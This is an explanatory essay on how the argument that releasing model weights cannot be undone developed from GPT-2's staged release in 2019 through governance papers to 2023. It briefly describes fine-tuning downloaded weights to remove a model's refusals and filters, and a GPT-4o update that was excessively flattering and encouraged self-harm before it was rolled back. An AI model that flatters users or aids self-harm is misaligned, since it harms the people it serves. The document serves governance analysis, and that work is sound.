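# Origins of the argument that releasing model weights cannot be undone, 2019–2023

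## What does it mean to say that a weight release cannot be undone?

An AI model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer who puts them online for anyone to download cannot get them back. Between 2019 and 2023, an argument developed in AI governance that developers and governments should treat releasing weights as a separate decision, with higher stakes than other ways of offering a model to the public, because nobody can reverse it. The history runs from GPT-2, a language model that the American company OpenAI published in stages in 2019, to two policy papers and the first government action on open weights in 2023.

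The phrase "cannot be undone" covers several losses of control, only one of which is strictly irreversible. Knowing what a model physically is helps to tell them apart.

### What a model consists of

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) distinguish four components that developers commonly share or withhold. The architecture is the model's design, including the types of layers in which it does its calculations and how they connect. The training code repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model performs its task well. The weights are the result of this process. The inference code runs the finished model.

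Producing the weights accounts for most of the expense. In 2023, Seger and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to train a frontier model cost $10 million to $100 million. Inference code costs very little by comparison. Other people can write their own or have a chatbot write it, and it need not match the original developer's version.

Carlini (2023), in *A ChatGPT clone, in 3000 bytes of C, backed by GPT-2*, showed how little code it takes to run a language model. The program would fit on about a page. It splits the user's text into word pieces, turns each piece into a row of numbers, and passes these through successive layers of multiplication and addition with the weights. The result is a score for each of some 50,000 possible next pieces. The program prints the piece with the highest score, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The only outside files Carlini needed were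 the weights and a vocabulary list.

Running a model also takes hardware, which is a serious hurdle for large models. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes whether a component is available from who can actually use it. Its example is Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta released for download. Running it locally takes at least eight high-end processors at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before servers and electricity, and around $300,000 at the model's original numerical precision. People can also rent such machines. The cost limits who can run a very large model today, but it does not stop anyone from keeping a copy until they can run it.

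### The arithmetic of copying

The size of a weight file follows from a single multiplication:

file size = number of weights × bytes per weight

The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights. At 4 bytes each, that comes to 6 gigabytes (GB). The file on Hugging Face, a website where people download models, is 6.43 GB (*gpt2-xl / pytorch_model.bin*).

Later developers mostly stored each weight in 2 bytes. The largest LLaMA model that Meta built in 2023 has 65 billion weights, so at 2 bytes each it takes up 130 GB. The documentation of a popular program for running such models, distributed by Debian, lists the model at 120 GB. The two figures agree if the documentation uses binary gigabytes, which are about 7 percent larger than decimal ones. It also lists a compressed version, with each weight stored less precisely, at 38.5 GB. Willison (2023) reports the same calculation from a lecture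 by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who explained that a 70-billion-weight Llama is 140 GB because each weight is a 2-byte number on disk.

The 6 GB and 130 GB files both fit on a cheap portable drive. At 100 megabits a second, the smaller takes about eight minutes to download and the larger just under three hours. Seger and colleagues observe that weight files are usually smaller than 256 GB and that people can share them easily and without leaving a trace.

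The biggest models now exceed that ceiling, but the conclusion still holds. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, as a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026). Kimi K3 has about 43 times as many weights as the largest LLaMA, but its file is only 12 times as big, at a little over half a byte per weight. It still fits on a two-terabyte portable drive.

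Every copy of the weights is as good as the original and can be used to make more, so a developer who deletes the original file leaves all the other copies intact.

### Hosted access, by contrast

With hosted access, the model stays on computers that the developer controls. Users send requests through an app or an API (an interface that other programs can use) and receive the model's answers but not its weights.

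The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sets out seven levels of openness, from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through chat applications and APIs, to models whose weights, training data and code are all free to download without restriction. Developers lose the ability to recall a model at the level where its weights become downloadable, whether or not the training data and code come with them.

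In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot, and outside evaluators then found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could restore the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI released for download. That model had more than 3 million downloads a month, and OpenAI could not roll it back in the same way.

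In the other, more drastic episode, the US government ordered Anthropic, another American AI company, on 12 June 2026 to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its hosted models. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that it would comply by disabling both models for every customer. Fortune (2026) reported that access ended late that day. Anthropic disputed the merits of the order. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, and Anthropic promised to begin restoring access on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). A model with hundreds of millions of users was therefore shut off and due back within three weeks. Had the weights been public, the same order could have stopped Anthropic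 from distributing them further, but it would not have affected copies already on other people's machines.

Hosted access is only partly reversible. Switching a model off does not erase the text or software that people have already made with it. If the weights leak or are stolen, the developer can no more withdraw access to those copies than it could after a deliberate release. The LLaMA weights leaked within about a week of Meta offering them to selected researchers.

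### Four claims in one

Someone who calls a weight release irreversible may have any of these in mind:

1. The developer cannot recall the copies.
2. The developer cannot make users install a fix.
3. The developer cannot watch how people use the model, or cut anyone off.
4. Users can remove the safeguards.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer can work with the sites that distribute its weights to stop further downloads. This does not remove copies people already have, which they can still share, for example over peer-to-peer networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats removal from the large hosting sites as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, but not to motivated ones. The claim that a release cannot be undone is therefore about existing copies. A developer could reverse a release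 by withdrawing the file before anyone downloaded it, but cannot count on doing so with a model that people are waiting for.

The host of a closed model can change it for all users at once, but a developer that has released weights can only publish a corrected version and leave users to decide whether to switch. Conscientious users may well do so, but Seger and colleagues add that people who want to exploit a flaw have an incentive to keep the flawed version. Companies that have built the model into their own products also inherit its flaws, and their customers get a correction only if those companies adopt it.

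Use of a model is also hard for anyone but its host to monitor. Solaiman and colleagues note that the operator of an API can check who its users are, limit their usage and block them at any time. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that once a model has been downloaded, the developer has no central point from which to observe its use. Many people, however, run downloaded models on rented computers or through specialised hosting companies. Kapoor and colleagues think that developers could arrange some monitoring with these companies, since the companies know which models they are running. Developers can also try to embed identifying marks in a model or its output, but such marks are harder to sustain once the weights are public. None of these measures lets a developer cut off someone who runs the model on a private machine.

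The claim about safeguards depends on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing than the original training, and most of its uses are ordinary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions adapting models to under-resourced minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. But fine-tuning can also weaken or remove a model's learned refusals, or add abilities that the developer had left out. Some developers of hosted models sell fine-tuning as a service and can inspect the data that customers submit, but when users fine-tune downloaded weights themselves, nobody else can inspect the data. Whoever holds the weights also controls the software around them, and so can remove any filters that the developer supplied with the model.

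Researchers have had some success in developing models that resist such tampering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a finding that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added afterwards, though it may also reduce useful abilities. Casper and colleagues nevertheless hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make undoing them burdensome.

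Of the four claims, only the one about recall is strictly about irreversibility, because it says the developer cannot return to the state before the release. The other three describe what the developer cannot do while others have copies. A developer that could delete every copy at will still could not see what users did or make them install an update, and some users would still remove the safeguards. But once it learned of serious trouble, it could quickly end all of this by deleting the copies, and then release a better version or none.

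The other three problems can also arise without irreversibility. A host that kept no records would not see misuse of its own model, but could still shut the model down. Kapoor and colleagues note that customers can sometimes train away a closed model's safeguards if its developer lets them fine-tune it, but the developer can withdraw the service. When weights cannot be recalled, the other three problems last. For example, an unpatched flaw stays available for as long as anyone keeps the file.

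The permanence of a weight release helps researchers repeat experiments, because they need the same model that the first team used. Kapoor and colleagues complain that companies undermine such work by regularly retiring their hosted models. Researchers can keep using a downloaded copy because the company cannot recall it.

Even if a developer keeps its weights private, others can eventually replicate the model, that is, train one of similar ability without the original weights. Seger and colleagues note that the new weights may differ from the old ones and work equally well or better. Replication also gets cheaper over time. They cite an estimate of at least $4.6 million for training GPT-3, the most powerful model of its kind in June 2020, and a theoretical cost of $450,000 for an equally powerful one by September 2022. The literature often uses "proliferation" to mean the spread of a model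 or its abilities by any route, whether release, leak, theft or replication. A developer that withholds its weights prevents the first of these, but the others can still happen at times it does not control.

### "Open-source" and "weight release"

Most of the texts from 2019–2023 call all this "open-sourcing" a model. The term comes from software, where it has had a fairly exact meaning since 1998. Open-source software has a licence that meets ten criteria, including free access to the source code, permission to make derived works and no discrimination between fields of use.

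AI developers used "open-source" more loosely. Meta called its Llama 2 model open-source, although the licence shut out companies with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade training other language models on its output. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, objected. Seger and colleagues set licences aside and followed what they considered increasingly common usage. They call a model open-source if the public can obtain at least its architecture and trained weights at no cost.

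That usage is serviceable, but "open source" refers to the code that programmers write rather than to the weights. A developer can publish all of its source code and withhold the weights, in which case outsiders have to pay to train the model themselves before they can run it. More often, developers release the weights and withhold the training code and data, which is why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* prefers "open-weight" for most such models. Kapoor and colleagues also define their "open foundation models" by the wide availability of the weights alone. A "weight release" means putting the weights online for anyone to download, under any licence.

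A licence can matter a good deal to a law-abiding business, but it does little to help a developer recall released weights. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, for example, required companies above a certain size to display the model's name in their products. A company that ignored this clause would breach the licence but still have a working copy of the model.

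## Why did OpenAI withhold GPT-2, and did it say that release was irreversible?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and released a technical paper, the code for running the model, and the weights of a much smaller version. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the training data. Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, called this the first time an AI laboratory had refused to open-source its work in the name of safety.

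The full GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion weights, usually called "parameters". OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, which it found by following links that users of the forum Reddit had rated well. Given a sentence or two, GPT-2 could continue for several paragraphs in a matching style, though a good result usually took a few attempts. OpenAI estimated that about half of its samples on familiar subjects, such as Brexit, were reasonable. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

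### Four sizes in nine months

*Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's February 2019 announcement, listed four possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abuse and fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI was concerned about scale, because fake content was already getting cheaper to produce and a good text generator would make it cheaper still. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and Jack Clark were among the seven people who signed the post.

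OpenAI also knew that other researchers had the skill to rebuild GPT-2 and publish the result. It reasoned that withholding the weights would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to return to the subject in six months.

The small model OpenAI released in February had 124 million weights. OpenAI first labelled it 117M and labelled the next model, which had 355 million, 345M, so both sets of numbers appear in the literature.

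OpenAI released the 355-million-weight model in May as part of what it called a staged release. In this approach, a developer publishes a family of models gradually and uses the time between releases to study the models, discuss their implications and look at the effects of each step. OpenAI judged the new model riskier than the first but much less risky than the full one, which wrote coherent text more easily. It also thought that many groups could already train something as good. The factors it weighed included the demand for beneficial uses, how much work a human still had to do to get usable text, when others were likely to publish an equivalent, evidence of actual use, and experts' guesses about uses that nobody could observe.

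At the same time, OpenAI shared the two larger models with selected partners in AI and security. It also published text generated by all four model sizes, with about 250,000 samples for each model and setting, so that outsiders could research how to detect it.

OpenAI released the 774-million-weight model in August and reported what it had learned since February. It had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet published a model of the full size. Some other developers had also adopted staged release. But Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University had found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI also thought a usable detector would probably have to be right 99.9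 to 99.99 percent of the time, while existing methods reached only the low to mid-90s.

In the post releasing the 774-million-weight version of GPT-2, OpenAI wrote that the Cornell result and similar work elsewhere made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". It planned to publish the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of that version led it to reconsider.

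In November 2019 OpenAI released all 1.5 billion of GPT-2's weights, together with a tool for detecting the model's output. Other developers had published larger language models since August, but OpenAI said it was completing its staged release plan partly to give later developers an example of the full process.

### Irreversibility in OpenAI's reasoning

OpenAI did not write in any of these announcements that a release could not be undone. The statement is also missing from the November version of *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its longer report on the release. Staff may have made the point in interviews or in conversation that year, but OpenAI's published reasons were the risk of misuse, the need for time to prepare, and the expectation that others would soon build the same thing.

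*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large AI models, likewise describes OpenAI as withholding GPT-2 in the hope of gaining time to test it for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

Buying time and avoiding an irreversible mistake are different reasons to withhold a model, though they often lead to the same decision. The first is that a release will do less harm later, because people will be better prepared. This would hold even if OpenAI could recall every copy. The second is that a developer who wrongly withholds a model can still publish it later, but one who wrongly publishes it cannot take it back. This would be a reason for caution even if nobody made use of the delay.

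Still, staged release is hard to explain without some background assumption that release is irreversible. If OpenAI could have recalled the weights, the quickest way to learn about the full model's risks would have been to publish it, watch what happened, and withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. Publishing a smaller model instead gives only indirect evidence about the larger one, but a developer has good reason to settle for that when it cannot withdraw the full model.

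Like any staged release, the plan also let OpenAI stop at any step but not take back the models it had already released. In August, OpenAI wrote that misuse of the 774-million-weight model might lead it to hold back the next one, but it did not suggest that it might withdraw the released model.

OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2 is consistent with taking irreversibility for granted, but it doesn't show that anyone there had worked out the implications. Companies often release hosted products gradually too, even though they can switch them off, because even a day of misuse does some harm. OpenAI also wanted a public discussion for its own sake, and a series of releases kept one going.

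If OpenAI had offered GPT-2 only through hosted access, it could have withdrawn that access later. In May 2019 Adam King launched TalktoTransformer, a website where visitors could try the newly released models, and OpenAI chose hosted access for GPT-3 in 2020.

Another difficulty is that small models can reveal the risks of larger ones only if those risks grow gradually with size. If GPT-2 had become useful to propagandists only at 1.5 billion weights, months of watching the smaller versions would have turned up nothing, and OpenAI would have learned of the problem after releasing the largest version, when it was too late to act. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as the output of text generators became more reliable and coherent.

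The pauses were also short, about three months each. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

### The evidence for the final release

The case for publishing the full model rested largely on OpenAI's report in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for using it that way and no actual cases.

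OpenAI's evidence about misuse was useful, but it covered only the smaller models, the largest of which had been public for less than three months. Such evidence was also hard for OpenAI to collect, because a developer cannot see what people do with weights on their own machines, and a careful propagandist would not have posted on a forum about using the models. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

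The second piece of evidence came from the partners at Cornell, who asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-weight model scored 6.07, the 774-million-weight model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* also reports that readers found selected samples from the 355-million-weight model credible about 66 percent of the time, and those from the two larger models about 75 percent. OpenAI reasoned that the full model added little to what people could already do with the 774-million-weight model, and said this made it more inclined to release the full model.

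This comparison between two neighbouring sizes is sound, but it depends on which model was released before. The full GPT-2 added 0.19 points over the 774-million-weight version, which had itself added 0.65 over the model that was public in July. Measured from that July model, the full GPT-2 added 0.84. The last increase looked small because OpenAI had already published the 774-million-weight version, which it could not take back, and that version had become the baseline. A developer who compares each release only with the previous one can make a large total increase without ever approving it as a whole.

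Terrorism and extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist Islamist and anarchist material. The resulting models could produce synthetic propaganda for each ideology. This showed that an extremist group could do the same, though not that any group was doing so. The full weights would give such a group a somewhat better model to start from.

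OpenAI built its detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an existing language model, to tell GPT-2's writing from the web pages in the training data. The detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, well short of the standard OpenAI had set in August. If a website had a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a program, a detector that was wrong about 5 percent of posts of either kind would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 that people wrote. Roughly five out of six accusations would be false. With 99.9 percent accuracy, the number of false accusations would fall to 990. OpenAI accepted that its detector was too weak to use alone and recommended combining it with human judgement, public education and information about where a text came from. It also noted that publishing the detector would help people who wanted to evade it.

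This evidence gave OpenAI decent grounds for thinking that the full model would add little in November 2019 to what was already in circulation. It was much less useful for predicting what people might do with the weights in later years, with better methods of fine-tuning, and a decision that nobody can reverse has to cover those years too. For that period, the case for release depended on the expectation that others would replicate GPT-2. If others were going to publish models as good or better anyway, as some already had, then a permanent release was tolerable because OpenAI's copy would not matter for long, whatever people eventually did with it.

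### What would the extra time achieve?

The public argument began within a day of the February announcement. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, tried to estimate how long withholding GPT-2 would delay others from building a similar model. He started from the previous model, GPT, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many weights, so he assumed it would need eighty processors for a month. A rented server with eight processors cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost roughly $50,000. Trial and error might double that to $100,000. Someone more patient could buy eight processors and train for ten months, for about $20,000.

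Howard expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months at those prices. He thought this delay was useful and compared it with computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw is expected to help people prepare before publishing the details. Releasing GPT-2 without warning would have resembled a "zero-day" attack, which exploits a flaw before anyone can defend against it.

But he also thought that the most likely attacker was a foreign government, which could easily spend $100,000 on a disinformation campaign. Delaying release would do little to stop a government, but it would keep the model from small organisations that might help with the defence. When asked whether it was right to release the model and bring malicious use sooner, or to withhold it and leave fewer defences, he said, "Frankly, I don't know."

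The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, rejected the comparison with computer security, which OpenAI had also drawn by calling its decision an experiment in responsible disclosure. EFF pointed out that a researcher who finds a software flaw keeps it quiet until the company has had a reasonable time to fix it, then publishes, but nobody could issue a fix for society's willingness to believe fake news. OpenAI had also set no date for a full release. EFF argued that no finite delay would reduce the danger, which would grow as powerful institutions built their own copies.

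That last claim seems too strong. Within months, people can improve detectors and get used to the idea of machine-written text, and OpenAI's partners started useful research in that time. But EFF was right that no particular event would mark the end of the danger. A researcher who finds a software flaw can publish once it is patched, whereas OpenAI had to decide for itself when it had waited long enough, using the kind of evidence it produced in November.

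EFF also objected to how OpenAI had handled the decision to withhold the model. OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before the announcement, and the headlines that followed included one about a robot apocalypse. Academics, who might have checked the claims, got no such access. The published risk assessment was a list of bullet points. EFF feared that other companies would use safety as an excuse for secrecy, so it wanted OpenAI to give academics the full model and to consult widely before making such decisions alone. OpenAI's partnerships in May partly addressed the complaint about access, but only for the institutions it chose.

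Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient and a researcher at Stanford, wanted the weights released. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He accepted strict limits on access to destructive technologies and knowledge of them, because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it. But a deceptive technology, he argued, loses most of its power once people know it exists. Stalin could have his enemies removed from photographs because few people knew this was possible. Photoshop later let schoolchildren do the same, and society coped well enough because everyone had heard of it.

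If Zhang is right about text, irreversibility matters less than it first appears, because copies of GPT-2 would last forever but could do less harm as readers grew warier. But his argument does not obviously require releasing the weights, since OpenAI could have made people aware of GPT-2 by showing them its output. Zhang answered that hardly anyone outside the field reads a company's research blog, while the websites and artworks that people build on released models reach a large public.

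He also made the more ordinary argument for openness, that researchers progress faster when they can build on one another's models and can catch exaggerated claims when they can test them. He did not think GPT-2 was good enough to be dangerous. In OpenAI's showpiece, a news story about English-speaking unicorns, the animals are named for their single horn and then described as having four.

Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, replied to Zhang in the same magazine. In *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), he was less worried about long fake articles than about astroturfing, the creation of fake public support. Somebody had flooded the American telecommunications regulator with comments against net neutrality, which people noticed because the comments followed nearly identical templates. GPT-2 could write any number of short comments that all differed. Zelikman thought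 Photoshop was a poor comparison because people mostly inform one another in words and use pictures for support. If readers learned to distrust all written comments, they would need another way to know who was human, and the methods he considered, such as verifying every user's identity, would change the internet for the worse.

Yet Zelikman also expected a working copy to appear online within a few months, whatever OpenAI did. He defended the decision mainly because it gave lawmakers some chance to respond and made researchers argue about publication while the stakes were fairly low. He would have supported a fixed delay if he had believed that the law and the field would deal with the problem in that time. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be wise for some deceptive technologies, and asked OpenAI to commit to a date. Both could accept a pause, but they disagreed about whether it should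 have a set end.

In May 2019, Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model like GPT-2 that writes news articles, and studied how to detect its output. OpenAI cited their finding that readers could find Grover's propaganda more plausible than human-written propaganda as a reason for caution. Other researchers cited the project as a reason to release, because the team had also found that models of this type were very good at recognising machine-written text. The Grover team initially kept its largest versions private.

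Defenders could get some of this benefit without the weights. For example, OpenAI's collection of sample texts let outsiders train detectors on the full model's output six months before its release. But the samples could not show how the model would write after fine-tuning, which OpenAI had found made detection less accurate. Researchers needed the weights to study that, so OpenAI gave them to a few groups, including a team at the University of Texas at Austin that worked on this problem.

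Howard, Zhang, Zelikman and EFF all argued about when OpenAI should release GPT-2 to the public, or who should get it first. None of them based an argument on the fact that OpenAI could not undo a release, probably because they all expected others to be able to rebuild the model soon. If the model would exist anyway, it mattered little whether OpenAI could withdraw its own copy.

### Two student replications

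In the spring of 2019, Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, set out to rebuild the full GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that the work took about 200 hours and that cloud services cost €600 to €800. Google provided the expensive part, about a week on a cluster of its specialised AI processors, free through a research programme. Leahy had already published two smaller models, one slightly larger than OpenAI's 355-million-weight version, and announced that he would release the full-sized one on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

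Leahy invited objections and received many. Clark and two colleagues from OpenAI talked with him for about an hour, which he found helpful, but a later conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, changed his mind. Leahy still stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2. But he now thought that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers should by then be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns. He believed nobody would pause to check a model if other researchers mocked or rushed ahead of those who did. He withheld the full-sized model as a gesture of good faith.

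Releasing Leahy's copy of GPT-2 would have made little practical difference, because the copy was poor. His *Addendum* (2019) compared the two models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's model scored 109.47. The record before GPT-2 was 99. Leahy doubted that his model was as dangerous as the smallest one OpenAI had released. He saw one remaining risk, that someone could use it as a starting point to train a better model with much less computing.

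Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, made the opposite decision in August, shortly after OpenAI published the 774-million-weight model. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights and put it online. They and two colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that it scored about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. The two students had no earlier experience with language models. Much of their code came from Grover, and they assembled their training data roughly as OpenAI had described, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved.

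They put the cost at about $50,000, the same as Howard's estimate for a single training run. That was the market value of the computing, which Google had again supplied for free.

Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy. They reasoned that if two beginners could copy the model, many others could too, and that keeping the weights private mostly deprived defenders of the best tool for recognising machine-written text. They called their release a reasonable first step towards countering future abuse.

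The argument is good, though the students were not quite as typical as they suggested. Few people with bad intentions could have persuaded Google to provide $50,000 worth of computing. But a government or a large company would not have needed Google's help, and those were the attackers Howard feared most.

OpenAI had written that same month that coordination was difficult but possible, and that nobody had published a model of the full size. Both statements were true when it wrote them. More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 without publishing it, but then two students published theirs. Because no one can undo a release, a single publication ends this kind of restraint permanently. If six groups hold a model and each has an independent 10 percent chance of publishing it, the chance that all six hold back is 0.9^6, or about 53 percent, so the model is published almost half the time. Leahy's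 decision to hold back and OpenAI's partnerships could delay that outcome but not rule it out.

### Clark's view in 2024

Looking back at the episode in June 2024, Jack Clark, who had by then moved to Anthropic, described a group of "wild-eyed technologists" who had used their model to make very confident claims about safety, policy and the future of the world (Clark, 2024, *Import AI 375*). In passages that Willison (2024) quotes in *GPT-2 five years later*, Clark maintains that such forecasts tend to come true at some point if they rest on a good understanding of the technology. He said people in his position had misjudged the timing, scale and severity of the harms. He thought this was a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy in the present.

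On this occasion, Clark applied the idea of irreversibility to the powers of governments. He wrote that policy works like a ratchet, and warned that if a regulator is given any power, "I guarantee we will not be able to take it back." In a longer extract in *gpt2 five years on*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he prefers a few proposals that would be good in any future to a confident bet on one particular future. He still supported a 2019 recommendation that governments monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically.

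By this standard, the GPT-2 delay was a minor mistake, if it was a mistake at all. OpenAI misjudged how dangerous the model was, waited nine months and then published it. Researchers lost some time, and small organisations went without a tool that richer ones could build. A law against releasing such models might have been much harder to repeal once the fear had passed.

Reproducing GPT-2 has since become much cheaper. When Clark's essay appeared, Willison put the price of training a GPT-2-class model from scratch at around $20. That figure fits the smallest of the four versions, which OpenAI released on the first day, so it isn't comparable to the $50,000 that the students at Brown reported for the largest. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy introduced nanochat, billed as the best ChatGPT that $100 can buy, which is listed in the *‘GPT-2’ directory* on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen. Leahy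 had spent several times that amount in 2019, using processors that Google lent him.

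## When did irreversibility become an explicit reason to keep weights private?

OpenAI used the argument in June 2020 when explaining why it would offer its new language model, GPT-3, through an API instead of releasing the weights. Others had come close before. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the possibility in an endnote in 2017, and Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone stated the general point in July 2019. Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford gave a much fuller version in a January 2022 book chapter.

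### Two precursors

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked whether the world would be better off if AI developers shared more of their work. By openness he mostly meant promptly publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, and he did not treat trained weights separately. A version of the paper was circulating by August 2016, when Krakovna mentioned it in *Clopen AI* (2016) as part of a year of discussion about openness.

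Bostrom worried mainly about a race. If every laboratory has the same algorithms, the leader's advantage shrinks. Suppose making an advanced AI safe takes six months of work after the AI is finished. A laboratory with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would fall behind a less careful rival.

He considered whether a laboratory could publish freely in the early years and stop when AI became dangerous. He thought this might work, because anything published early would probably have spread by then anyway. But he added in an endnote that if it proves "easier to switch from closed to open" than to go back, a laboratory that starts out open gives up the chance to stay closed for now and open up later.

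That is an argument from option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. But Bostrom left it conditional, and he was writing about a laboratory's policy of openness. A laboratory can reverse that policy by ceasing to publish, but this doesn't recall what it has already published.

Bostrom also saw a drawback in being able to reverse a decision to be open. Openness can reassure rivals that they will share in the benefits of advanced AI, which gives them less reason to rush. A laboratory cannot credibly promise this if it remains free to stop sharing its work later. Public weights make the promise more credible because the developer cannot take them back when its interests change.

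In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues observed that other people often reproduced new AI algorithms within days or weeks, and expected that limiting the spread of a dangerous one would be difficult. They thought withholding code would not fully work on its own, since some developers would not comply and well-funded attackers could steal it. They were more hopeful that a combination of measures could hold back less capable attackers. Two of the co-authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, signed the GPT-2 announcement a year later.

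They wanted researchers to study arrangements such as "central access licensing", a commercial form of hosted access. The provider can limit how fast anyone uses the model, which makes mass fraud harder, and can forbid harmful uses in its terms. Companies already sold image recognition and similar services this way. The group asked whether this arrangement could also improve security, but noted that a determined customer might reconstruct the model from its outputs.

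They even considered chips that would limit the number of copies of a trained model by preventing anyone from copying it without first deleting the original. Such a chip is only worth building if copying is otherwise hard to stop, so the group clearly understood the problem. But they argued for sometimes withholding research because publication gives attackers better tools. When they discussed openness, they did not give the fact that publication cannot be undone as a separate reason.

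### The access ratchet

Ovadya, of the Thoughtful Technology Project, and Whittlestone, of the University of Cambridge, wrote *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) while OpenAI was partway through its staged release of GPT-2. The paper traced the steps by which a new technique for producing synthetic media (computer-generated or altered text, images, audio and video) comes to do harm.

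To use voice cloning, criminals first have to hear of it, believe that it would help them, and find people who can make it work. It helps if the technique fits a business they already run, such as telephone fraud, and they will continue only if it pays well enough. A technique that has come this far is much harder to deal with than one that has only appeared in a paper. Ovadya and Whittlestone called this the "access ratchet", because "increased access to technology cannot generally be undone".

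This seems to be the earliest research paper on AI release to state unconditionally that releasing model weights cannot be undone. Someone may well have said the same in a blog post or interview during the dispute over GPT-2 in spring 2019.

The ratchet is broader than the irreversibility of a weight release. Ovadya and Whittlestone's example of a technique that had barely become more accessible was Face2Face, which changes a person's expressions in a video in real time. It had existed for three years, but its creators had not shared their code and nobody had made an easy product from it, so misuse was much less likely. Synthetic faces, by contrast, had been possible for over a year when websites appeared that let anyone generate one instantly, with no technical skill. The owner of such a website can shut it down, but its visitors will still know what the technique is good for. If the weights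 are public, the tool also remains available.

Their paper is also a guide to the choices between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They sorted these by what a developer releases, when, and to whom:

| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Content | a working system, source code, training data, trained models, or only a paper |
| Timing | at once, on a set date, after periodic reviews, after an outside event such as someone else's replication, or in stages |
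| Distribution | everyone, applicants approved one by one, people with an audited safety level, or a trusted research community |

Ovadya and Whittlestone looked to other fields for ways to make these choices. In biology, specialist bodies sort microorganisms into risk groups, each with its own rules. Work at the lowest level can be done on an open bench, while Ebola, at the highest, requires special clothing and an airlock. In computer security, dedicated organisations coordinate the disclosure of flaws so that they can be fixed before they become public. University review boards assess studies on human subjects before they begin and can suspend them later.

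No board could have that last power over a model whose weights are public. A board that oversaw weight releases would have to do nearly all of its useful work before the release, when it knew least about the consequences. This conclusion follows fairly directly from Ovadya and Whittlestone's ratchet, though they did not draw it themselves.

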